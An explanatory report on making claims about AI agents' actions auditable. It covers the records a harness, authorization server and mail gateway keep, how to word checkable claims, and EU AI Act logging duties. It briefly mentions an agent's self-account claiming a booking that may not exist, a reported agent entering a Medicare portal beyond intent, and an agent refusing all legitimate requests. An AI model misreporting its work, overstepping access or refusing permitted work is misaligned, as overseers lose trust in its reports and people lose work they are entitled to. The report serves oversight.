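# Auditable records of AI agent actions and checkable claims about them

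## AI agents, their records and who writes them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools. It can send an email, edit a file or make a payment, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. The agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. A record is a stored entry about an event, and a log is an ordered collection of records. Operators keep records of what their agents do because someone may later dispute what happened, when the action can no longer be observed. Banks keep ledgers and hospitals log who opened a patient's file for much the same reason.

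*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether it broke policy, and who or what was responsible.

For this situation they distinguish three terms that people often use loosely. Accountability is the goal, met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system has auditability when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from the available evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Their thesis that no agent system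 can be accountable without auditability follows almost directly from these definitions, but auditability does not guarantee that anyone will audit the system.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a smaller case, made up for teaching without running an agent. A firm has a document agent that is allowed to read one matter folder (the documents on a single piece of client work), summarise it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". To check that statement for March 2026, an auditor must know which systems an outgoing email passes through and what each could record.

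### The path of one email

Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a document to the outside lawyer on the matter. The request goes to the harness, the software that runs the agent. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term for the system that lets a model work as an agent by handling inputs, managing tool calls and returning their results. The harness passes the employee's words to the model with a list of the available tools. The model often runs on another company's servers.

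The model's reply is only text. The model never runs anything on its own, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the same models. It returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case a recipient and an attachment. The harness extracts the arguments and runs the operation. It then sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the tool call and the result, and repeats the cycle until a reply contains no tool calls.

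A tool call is therefore only a request for an action. The harness may reject it, or the mail server may be down, so the log can contain a well-formed request for an email that nobody received. What the operator can record also depends on whose computer runs the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and for those the operator's harness has only what the servers return. An operator that writes its own email tool runs the code itself and can record the sending directly.

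At the firm, a person has to approve an email with an attachment before it is sent. The approval goes through an authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, records each one as a grant and signs the grant. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from data and that others can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly those data, but not that the data are true.

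The grant names the recipient and identifies the attachment by its hash, a short string that a program computes from the file. The same file always produces the same hash, and a changed file produces, for all practical purposes, a different one. An auditor can compare two hashes to tell whether the file a person approved is the file that left the firm, without opening either file.

The harness then sends the email to the mail gateway, the server through which all of the firm's external email passes. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) sets out the internet standard for this handover. A server that accepts a message replies "250 OK" and takes responsibility for the message. It also adds a line at the top of the message that identifies the sending machine and itself and gives the date and time. Each further server that relays the message adds another such line. Delivery can still fail after a server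 has accepted the message. The failure notice then comes back as a separate email, perhaps after the harness has logged a success and the agent has told the employee that the document is on its way.

In Zhao and colleagues' case, the last part of this process takes four seconds. On 4 March 2026, the authorization server logs the approval at 10:02:11, the agent's log records the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15, along with a hash of the attachment that the gateway computed itself.

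Real mail services differ in how much of this they record. Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery* has fields for each recipient's address, the time in microseconds, the stage of delivery, and the name and hash of every attachment. Microsoft's *Message trace in the new Exchange admin center in Exchange Online* describes summary reports that include the sender, the recipient, the start of the subject line and the delivery status, but no attachment hash. An auditor with only such a report could establish that an email went to the outside lawyer, but not which document was attached. Message trace also covers only the last 90 days, so a search in July 2026 would find nothing from March.

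| System on the path | What it could record | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | The employee's request; a click on a confirmation button, with account and time | The agent's own software |
| Model provider's servers | Each request from the harness and each reply, tool calls included | The provider |
| Harness | Messages, tool calls with their arguments, and tool results | The harness |
| Authorization server | The grant, the approver's account, the recipient, the attachment hash and the time | The authorization server |
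| Mail gateway | Sending account, recipient, time, delivery status and, on some services, the attachment hash | The gateway |
| Recipient's mail server | Arrival of the message, with the lines that earlier servers added | The recipient's organisation or its mail provider |

The writer of a record is the person or system that creates it, which is often not the one that stores it or hands it over. At the firm, the identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the delivery log, but neither writes the entries. An auditor needs to know who wrote a record and who could have changed it since, because trust in the record depends on both.

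An independent record of an agent's actions comes from something that neither the agent nor its harness controls. The gateway log qualifies, but it still belongs to the firm, so a financial auditor would rank it below evidence from outside. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. Under the standard, auditors should test the accuracy and completeness of information the company produced, or the controls over them. The recipient's mail server logs would rank higher because they come from outside the firm, but the firm's auditor may be unable to get them. Many agents start out with the harness as the only writer of their records. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found this in all sixteen agent frameworks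 they examined.

### Configuration, log, effects and self-account

An operator that offers an auditor "the records" may have any of four things in mind, and they support quite different conclusions.

The configuration consists of the settings in force before a run: the model, the tools, the limits on each tool, and the steps that need approval. In the constructed case, the firm's list of tools lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves one outside lawyer, and the settings include an approval step. An auditor can learn from these settings that the agent could have emailed a newspaper, but not whether it did so in March or whether the approval step ran each time, because a configuration doesn't record events. A screenshot of the approval setting shows only what the setting was on the day it was taken, though it is easy to produce and looks persuasive.

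The harness records the agent's steps in the run log. Anthropic's guide calls the complete version a transcript, which includes the model's outputs, reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. The log comes closer than any other source to explaining how the agent arrived at a particular email. Its weakness is that the software that did the work also wrote the log.

Effects are the traces that an action leaves in other systems, such as the gateway's delivery entry or a new row in a database. The same guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", although the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For agents that work through a web browser, the guide describes tests that check the underlying system for the order, since a confirmation page alone does not establish that one exists. Effects are also incomplete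 records. A delivery entry does not show why the email was sent or who approved it, and where people share the agent's mail account, it may not even establish that the agent was the sender.

The line about the flight is a self-account, the agent's own description of what it did. Readers can easily mistake it for stronger evidence, because the harness stores it in the same file as the tool calls and their results. To address this, Dai and colleagues label every passage in a record by its author. They distinguish the agent's words, which they call narration, from tool output that the harness filed and from material that a party outside the harness wrote. Tool output is more direct evidence of an action's effect than narration is, but it still reaches the reader through the harness.

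Asking the agent afterwards what it did adds little evidence. The model works from the messages the harness sends it, so its answer about an email in March is unlikely to be more reliable than those messages. Similarly, under the PCAOB's standard for auditors, questioning a company's staff does not by itself provide sufficient evidence to conclude whether a control is effective.

### Occurrence and completeness

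Financial auditors break the question of whether a set of books is right into separate assertions, two of which apply to agents almost unchanged. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains them in a guide to ISA 315 (Revised 2019), the international standard on assessing the risk of misstatements. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened and pertain to the organisation. Completeness means that the books include everything that belongs in them.

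An auditor tests occurrence by picking entries from the sales ledger and tracing each one back to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order. To test completeness, the auditor works in the opposite direction, from customers' orders to the ledger, because a sale that nobody entered can't appear in any sample drawn from the ledger.

For the document agent, the occurrence test checks whether each email in the agent's log appears at the gateway. An entry with no matching delivery may be a failed attempt or a fabrication. The completeness test checks whether every external email recorded at the gateway from the agent's account appears in the agent's log. The requirement that events pertain to the organisation becomes a requirement that the agent sent the email, rather than a colleague using the same account.

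Completeness is the harder of the two to establish, because an auditor can only test it against another list. Comparing the agent's log with the gateway's records can reveal missing emails, but only those sent through the gateway. If the agent also had a browser tool and could reach a webmail site, emails sent from that site might be missing from both lists, and the lists would still agree. The agent's configuration lists its tools, so the auditor can use it to see which other routes were open. A signature on the log does not establish completeness, because it will still verify if entries were missing when the log was signed.

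The firm's sentence must satisfy both occurrence and completeness. "A person approves" concerns occurrence, meaning that a person did approve a given email. "Every" concerns completeness, which is much harder to prove because a single unapproved email that appears on no list would make the sentence false. The sentence also doesn't specify the policy, the period, the records or the rule for judging them, so the firm and its auditor could agree on every log entry and still disagree about whether the sentence is true.

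## Writing a claim that records can settle

Many public claims about agents are harder to check than the firm's sentence, and "Our agent is safe" is an extreme case. One reader may take it to mean that the agent never emails client documents to strangers, another that it ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and checking these two readings would require different records. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both comply with a rule. If they could, the rule is probably too vague to audit against. "Safe" fails this test because a firm whose agent emailed a client's file to a newspaper could call the agent safe, since the client lost nothing, or unsafe, since nobody approved the email.

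"Every action is logged" sounds more exact, but it leaves open what counts as an action, which details an entry holds and who writes it. "Every" also requires a count from somewhere other than the log. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, writes this as a ratio:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of events an auditor expects under an independently written rule, and M is the number of those events with at least one validated record. If 40 emails needed a record and 38 have a validated one, C is 38/40, or 0.95. An operator that takes N from the log will get 38 out of 38, because the two emails without records are counted in neither number. Even when C is 1, an action outside the expected set could have gone unrecorded.

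### "No evidence" statements

"We saw no sign of access" reports the result of a search. OpenAI made a claim of this kind in October 2026, after prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had "no indications" of the engineer "inappropriately accessing" its model weights, code or customer data, or taking them out of the company. The statement concerns a person, but companies describe their agents in the same way. OpenAI's statement would be true whether investigators had read complete access logs for every system that stores the weights or those systems kept no logs at all. The meaning of "inappropriately" also depends on an access policy that the statement doesn't name.

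An OpenAI model acting as an agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, the date given by the prime minister. OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that the company's review found no evidence that the model reached individual patient records. OpenAI also said that its models "took actions we did not intend", but did not identify the actions. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin (2026) reported on the dispute in late September, in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*. By then, a review of archived copies of the site had found that its code directed visitors to an address that required no login, and security researchers doubted whether the agent had needed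 to hack anything. The logs might show which files the model requested, but they would not settle whether a request was unauthorised until someone stated the access rule.

Auditors also issue negative findings, but on stricter terms. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, governs assurance work on matters other than past financial accounts. A practitioner who gives "limited assurance" under this standard reports whether anything has come to light that suggests the information is materially wrong. The practitioner bases that conclusion on the procedures performed and the evidence obtained, and must plan enough work for the result to be meaningful. An operator could do the same by stating which records it searched, who or what wrote them, what period they cover and what it searched for. An outsider with access to the log could then repeat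 the search behind a finding such as "the gateway's delivery log is complete for March and lists no email from the agent's account to this newspaper's domain".

### The definition and where it comes from

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required, and the decision rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The claim must also name who writes the records, and an auditor must be able to obtain them. The parties agree on all of this before anyone looks at the records. An auditable claim can still be false, and it may be impossible to settle, for example if a storage failure destroys a record the verdict depends on.

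The definition adapts the conditions under which a practitioner may accept an engagement under ISAE 3000. Before accepting, the practitioner must determine that the criteria (the benchmarks for judging the subject matter) are suitable and that the necessary evidence is likely to be obtainable. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them in similar circumstances. The standard expressly excludes vague descriptions of expectations. The people who will rely on the report must also have access to the criteria. If a condition is not met and the parties cannot fix the problem, the practitioner must normally decline the engagement.

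For an agent, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. Zhao and colleagues leave out materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), sampling and the auditor's independence, so their verdicts are not professional assurance opinions.

The order of work matters because someone who has seen the records can word a claim to exclude any violations they show. A firm that knew of an unapproved email on 6 March could claim compliance for 7 to 31 March. Under ISAE 3000, which addresses a related problem, the practitioner may not accept a change in the terms of the engagement without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. A lack of evidence for a stronger conclusion does not justify switching to limited assurance. But these rules bind the practitioner, and an auditor can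 rarely prove that a firm had not already read its own logs when it drafted the claim. Publishing the claim before the month begins would remove that doubt.

A record can have all the right headings and still be too vague or empty to settle a claim. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), which draws on Zhao and colleagues' work, examines records of how an institution settled a disputed status, such as whether to accept an item into a dataset. Brandes made 164 variants of three synthetic records, put one defect in each variant, and ran an automatic check of their structure. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were empty. Because Brandes planted the defects, the figures do not estimate how often real records fail. They do suggest that, for claims about agents, software can confirm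 that a policy field exists, but a person has to judge whether the words "current company policy" identify a policy.

### The fields of a claim

For an agent that sends email, "actions and period covered" consists of five fields: the agent, the action, the recipient, the subject and the time window. The policy, the records and the decision rule bring the total to eight, and an ambiguity in any of them can change the verdict.

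"The document agent" may refer to one version or to whatever ran under that name. The sample log entries in Zhao and colleagues' case carry the identifier doc-agent/2.4.1. If the firm had installed a new version on 15 March that skipped the approval step, a claim about version 2.4.1 could still be true while a claim about "the document agent" was false. Delegation creates a similar ambiguity. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service, and a log that records only the second agent's call. If the second agent sends an unapproved email, that contradicts a claim about "the agent and any agent it delegates to" but not a claim about the first agent alone.

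If employees share the agent's mail account, the firm must choose between claiming "every email the agent sent" and "every email from the agent's account". The gateway's list of emails is enough for the second wording. The first also requires evidence of each email's sender, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway.

The verb that describes the action needs the same care. "Sent" could mean that the agent requested an email, that the gateway accepted it or that the recipient's server received it. An unapproved email that bounced is a violation under only some of these meanings. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) sets out the limits of what each type of record in a messaging system can establish. For example, a sender's signature supports a claim about who wrote a message but does not establish that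 the message was delivered.

The Medicare dispute was also partly about verbs. OpenAI said its model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, while Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it also wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that allegation in September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). If he was right, "the agent read no patient records" could still be true, but "the agent changed nothing on the server" would be false. A claim should also specify the arguments that determine what an action does, such as an email's recipient and attachment or a payment's amount.

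The word "external" needs a definition. The firm's policy, P-7, counts any address outside the domain example-firm.com as external, so an email to a subsidiary with its own domain needs approval, while one to a contractor with a firm address does not. An internal mailing list that forwards to outsiders is harder to classify, because the agent itself wrote only to an internal address. If a person approves an email to the outside lawyer and the agent blind-copies a second recipient, whether the email complies depends on whether the approval has to name every recipient or just one.

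"Subject" is the easiest field to misread, because software already uses the word as a label for several different things:

- In Zhao and colleagues' sample log, the subject is user:alvarez, the employee for whom the agent acts.
- In Brömme's sample approval record, a human analyst is the "actor" and the subject is the agent to which the approval relates.
- In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which describes signed statements about work done with agents, the subject is the outcome, such as a change to a program's code.
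- In privacy theory, the subject is the person whom the information is about.
- In an email, it is the line that gives the topic. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), a paper on software that prevents data leaks, uses the word in both this sense and the privacy sense.

The word "subject" makes the rule "the subject must consent before a document leaves the firm" ambiguous. Suppose Alvarez has the agent send a client's medical report to an expert witness. If "the subject" means the user, Alvarez's own approval satisfies the rule. If it means the person in the report, the client has to consent. A claim is clearer if it instead uses "the user", "the person the data describe" or "the topic", which are hard to confuse.

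The dates in a claim need a time zone. An email sent at 23:30 UTC on 31 March 2026 is sent at 01:30 on 1 April in Paris. If nobody approved it, it contradicts a claim about March in UTC but not one about March in Paris time. March also starts earlier in Paris, at 23:00 UTC on 28 February, but the difference is one hour at the start of the month and two at the end because Paris changes to summer time on 29 March. Zhao and colleagues' worksheet gives the period as 1–31 March 2026 with no time zone, although the log entries are in UTC.

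The claim must also state which event sets an email's date, since a person may approve it just before midnight and the gateway may deliver it just after. Approval can also come much earlier, so an auditor judging an email from 1 March may need approval records from February. The records may therefore have to cover a longer period than the claim does.

A claim about compliance with a policy needs the policy's version as well as its name. Suppose version 2 of P-7 accepted a click in the chat window as approval, but version 3, in force from 10 March, did not. An email sent on 6 March after such a click would have complied with the policy in force that day, but it would contradict a claim that all actions in March met version 3. Brömme's sample record avoids this confusion by storing the version next to the policy's name in each approval.

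Whether records can settle a claim also depends on the kind of rule involved. Nian and colleagues confine mechanical checking to structural policies, such as "tool X requires prior user approval", which software can evaluate from recorded fields. They prove that if the relevant records all lack a field the policy requires, the policy is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. A rule such as "discloses no identifying information" concerns meaning, so somebody has to read the document and judge, even when every field is present.

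If a claim names a record but not the system that writes it, people can dispute which record counts. "The approval log" could be the chat interface's list of clicks or the authorization server's list of grants. In the constructed case, the agent emailed an attachment to press@example.net on 6 March after a click in its chat interface, but the server held no grant for that email. The email satisfies the claim only if "the approval log" means the interface's list.

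The records must also be obtainable. ISAE 3000 lists reasons why expected evidence may be unavailable, including the timing of the practitioner's appointment, a document retention policy, inadequate information systems and restrictions the responsible party imposes. The 90-day limit on Microsoft's message trace is one such restriction.

The decision rule determines how many exceptions defeat the claim and what happens when a record is missing. If one email in 400 lacked approval, the verdict would be "contradicted" under a rule that requires every email to comply, but "supported" under a rule that allows exceptions in up to 1% of emails. Zhao and colleagues allow no exceptions. They also include a third verdict, "undecidable". Without it, an auditor whose copy of the grant log had a gap would have to treat any email sent during the gap as either approved or a violation, with no evidence for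 either.

### Rules about flows of information

P-7 covers whether a person approved a transmission, but not whether the information was appropriate for its recipient. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, the same disclosure may be proper in one setting and improper in another, depending on the norms of each. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of the theory in formal logic.

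A rule in this style specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about) and the type of information. It can also add a transmission principle, which is a condition on the exchange, such as strict confidentiality. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* gives the example that a student may tell a parent their own grades. The student is both sender and subject, the parent is the recipient, and grades are the type of information.

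Norms in Barth and colleagues' model can allow or forbid a flow, and they can refer to past and future actions, for example by requiring prior consent. Barth and colleagues report that the model captures many of the privacy notions in US laws on health, children's and financial data. Several questions about compliance can be answered with standard procedures in temporal logic, which deals with the order of events. The *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) notes that the 2006 work could specify rules in a rich logic but enforce them only in a much simpler one. Later researchers developed ways to check recorded events against more expressive rules.

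In these terms, P-7 specifies a sender (the agent), a recipient, and prior approval as the transmission principle, but no subject or type of information. The agent could therefore attach one client's file to an email for another client's lawyer and still comply if a careless employee approved it. A richer rule might allow the agent to send a matter's outside lawyer only documents about that matter's client. To check compliance with that rule, an auditor would need a reliable record of whom each document is about, which neither the gateway nor an attachment's hash provides. The firm can adopt the richer rule for its own conduct and limit its public claim to the part that records can settle.

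The theory also helps to separate a missing rule from a missing record. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, an online guide to contextual integrity, gives three possible outcomes of comparing a flow with the norms: conformance, breach and lacuna, where no norm covers the flow. An email without an attachment is a lacuna under P-7. The policy has no rule for such emails, so better logging would not help an auditor judge them.

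### One action, every action, no action

The evidence a claim needs also depends on its logical form. "The agent did X" is the easiest to support, because a single authenticated record of the event can be enough. For example, a gateway entry can support the claim that the agent emailed the outside lawyer on 4 March, if the firm can tie the entry to the agent. Refuting the claim takes more work, because the auditor must show that the event is absent from a record that would have contained it.

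"Every X met rule P" requires a complete list of the Xs and evidence about each one. The March claim has this form, and its core can be written as:

∀e ∈ E, ∃g: covers(g, e) and approved(g) < sent(e)

E is the set of emails within the claim's scope, and g is a grant. A grant covers an email if it names the same recipient and attachment hash. The claim is that every email in E is covered by a grant that a person approved before the email was sent.

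A single email disproves the claim if no such grant exists for it. Because this condition is a claim about absence, Zhao and colleagues require the grant log to be complete for the relevant period before an auditor treats a missing grant as a violation. With a partial log, the auditor could not tell an unapproved email from an approved one whose record was lost.

If the agent sent no emails in March, E is empty and the formula makes the claim true. An agent that refused every legitimate request would therefore have a perfect record under P-7, so an operator ought to report how many emails the claim covered. Researchers who test information sharing have encountered the same problem. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* simulates exchanges among several parties and scores both withholding information when norms forbid sharing and sharing it when norms permit.

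"The agent never did X" is usually the hardest form of claim to support, because the evidence must cover every route by which X could have happened. A complete gateway log might be enough to support "the agent never emailed a newspaper" if no email can leave any other way. "The agent never disclosed client data to a newspaper" also requires records of web forms, shared links and chat messages, and somebody has to recognise client data in each. A single authenticated instance refutes either claim. An operator without records for all these routes should limit the claim to a route it has records for, as in "no email from the agent's account passed the gateway to these domains in March".

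### From the firm's sentence to the March claim

The firm's sentence was "a person approves every external email". The present tense suggests a standing practice, but records describe a past period, so the first revision is "a person approved every external email in March 2026". That still includes emails that employees wrote themselves, so the second revision is "a person approved every external email that the document agent sent in March 2026".

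"External" then becomes "to an address outside example-firm.com", and the claim narrows to emails with an attachment, since P-7 covers only those. This restriction also helps auditors, who can compare attachments by their hashes.

"A person approved" takes the most work. Version 3 of P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before sending, and grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve a batch in a single step. With these requirements in the policy, the claim itself can be short:

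> Every email with an attachment that the document agent sent to an address outside example-firm.com from 1 to 31 March 2026, UTC, met policy P-7, version 3.

Apart from the time zone, this follows Zhao and colleagues' worksheet. Alongside the claim, the worksheet lists three records, each from a different writer: the agent's log, the authorization server's grant log and the gateway's delivery log. Under the decision rule, one email shown to violate P-7 contradicts the claim. The records support the claim only if the delivery log is complete for March and every email in scope has a valid grant. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

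The worksheet also has a line for what the records cannot settle, which here includes what Alvarez understood or intended and who bears legal responsibility. Brömme similarly attaches a stated limitation to every evidence claim. Such a line is useful because, as Brandes explains, people read status words too broadly, taking "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use". They could misread "supported" in the same way.

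The rewritten claim covers much less than the original sentence. It does not cover a confidential document pasted into the body of an email. One approval for a batch of twenty documents satisfies the policy, though many readers of the original sentence would imagine a person looking at each email. The claim also applies only to March and to one version of the policy, and it does not establish whether the person who approved a document had opened it.

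An operator could exploit this by narrowing a claim until it is true and then advertising the verdict as if it applied to the original sentence. ISAE 3000 offers some protection in professional engagements. Criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they produce information or a report that misleads its intended users, and the practitioner should consider which parts of the subject matter the engagement leaves out and why. By that standard, the firm could not fairly cite a supported March claim as proof that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues keep the original sentence at the top of the worksheet and advise operators to keep the worksheet with the public claim so readers can compare the two. The firm could also extend P-7 to all external emails, which would bring its claim closer to the original sentence but require many more approvals.

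### Six common claims

Zhao and colleagues apply the same method to six claims that operators often make. Five concern the agent or its logs, and the sixth concerns a test result, which needs different evidence. They illustrate the sixth with CatchBench, their own benchmark for methods that detect over-privileged configurations, which give an agent more access than its task needs. On 1,187 configurations from six sources, a combination of five rules had an F1 score of 0.654. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it.

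That figure is less impressive given that flagging every configuration scores 0.601. Scores for the five rules ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six sources, and on two of them the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. On one source, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored a perfect 1.000, so a high score there reflected how its makers had built the data. An operator who quoted only the overall score would hide all of this, so the evidence for the last claim in the table includes a comparison for each source.

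In the table, a correlation identifier is a value that appears in different systems' records when the records concern the same action. A checkpoint is a short fingerprint of a log at a given moment, which another party holds so that later rewriting of the log can be detected.

| Claim as stated | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run records for the model, its tool definitions and each control, such as the approval step, match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
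| "Every external action is logged." | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach; entries include the effect-setting arguments and a correlation identifier | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | For each action, a grant from the authorization server that a user approved, that covers the action's arguments and that was valid when the action ran | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
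| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy's text and the version in force, applied to the records for the two preceding claims; the claim is undecidable if a required field is absent | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and links between entries verify against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; a record that the agent does not write serves as the test of completeness | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
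| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The name of the evaluated object and the tool version; a comparison with a trivial method on each data source; a rerun with fixed software versions | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment or data source |

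## What laws and standards require to be logged

Some of the records needed to check claims about AI agents may soon be compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to produce logs, and standards bodies are working out the technical details. But these duties don't start until December 2027, and many office agents will fall outside them. Most of the other documents that operators cite on logging are drafts or voluntary schemes.

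### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the Act covers how a system is built, and Articles 19 and 26(6) cover who keeps its logs. The two main parties with duties under the Act are providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, so an agent's operator is normally its deployer. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both its provider and its deployer.

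*Article 12*, reproduced on a European Commission web page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 specifies what the log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The last item is the closest Article 12 comes to requiring a record of human approval, and the article has no equivalent requirement for an agent that sends emails or pays invoices.

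Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

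The condition about control matters for operators that rent an agent. If the agent runs on the provider's servers and the operator can't export its logs, the duty to keep them falls mainly on the provider. The operator may then have nothing to show an auditor unless it secures access by contract. The Act does require a written agreement further up the supply chain, between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or tools. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act requires this agreement to specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use the agreement to obtain the model company's record of requests and replies.

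The same Regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order companies to retain data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. This power applies only to systems the Office supervises directly, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. For these companies, a retention order could matter more than the six-month minimum.

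### When an agent counts as high-risk

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so acting autonomously does not by itself make an agent high-risk. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

One is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of the amendments, mentions biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The list also includes the administration of justice, but that entry concerns tools that help courts and similar bodies research and apply the law, so the document agent would probably not be high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk. Annex III exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only carry out a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

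An operator can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. If the firm set its document agent to rank job applicants, under Article 25 the firm would count as the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties in Articles 12 and 19. The company that sold the agent would have to hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. In that case, the firm would have to build the logging without this help.

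The other route is Annex I, which lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by one of those laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. The 2026 amendments narrowed what counts as a safety component. A system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, with no bearing on safety. For example, an agent that controls a lift's doors would qualify, but one that answers passengers' questions would not.

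The Act also applies to providers established outside the EU if they place AI systems on the EU market, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### When the duties start

Article 12 was due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the amending Regulation postponed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) reports that the Regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) will now apply from **2 December 2027** for Annex III uses and **2 August 2028** for Annex I products, because all three are in the sections of the Act that the Regulation postponed. The Regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and to national authorities that member states had not yet set up.

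So no operator had a duty under Article 12 in March 2026, when the firm made its claim. An operator that says it already "complies with Article 12" is describing something it does voluntarily.

If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Providers often change agents by replacing the model or adding tools, and it is unclear from the preamble whether a new model counts as a significant change. An operator buying an agent in 2028 should ask whether it is high-risk and when its provider first marketed that version.

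The European Union's amending Regulation removes AI in machinery from most of the Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including ones that reflect Article 19, to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Those ranges include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so deployers would still have to keep logs even where the provider's duty to keep them was reduced.

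### Two unfinished logging standards

Standards are supposed to turn Article 12's general wording into specifications engineers can build to. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity applies only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard against the Act and listed it in the Official Journal.

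ISO/IEC 24970 is a general international standard on AI system logging. The European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division as deliberate, with the international standard setting the technical specification and the European one mapping it to the law.

ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. The cover of the earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a voting period from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, and the standard had reached final draft by June. It is less clear whether it has been published, which operators can check in ISO's own catalogue. The German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, dates the international text to 2026 but still lists the German version as a project based on the final European draft.

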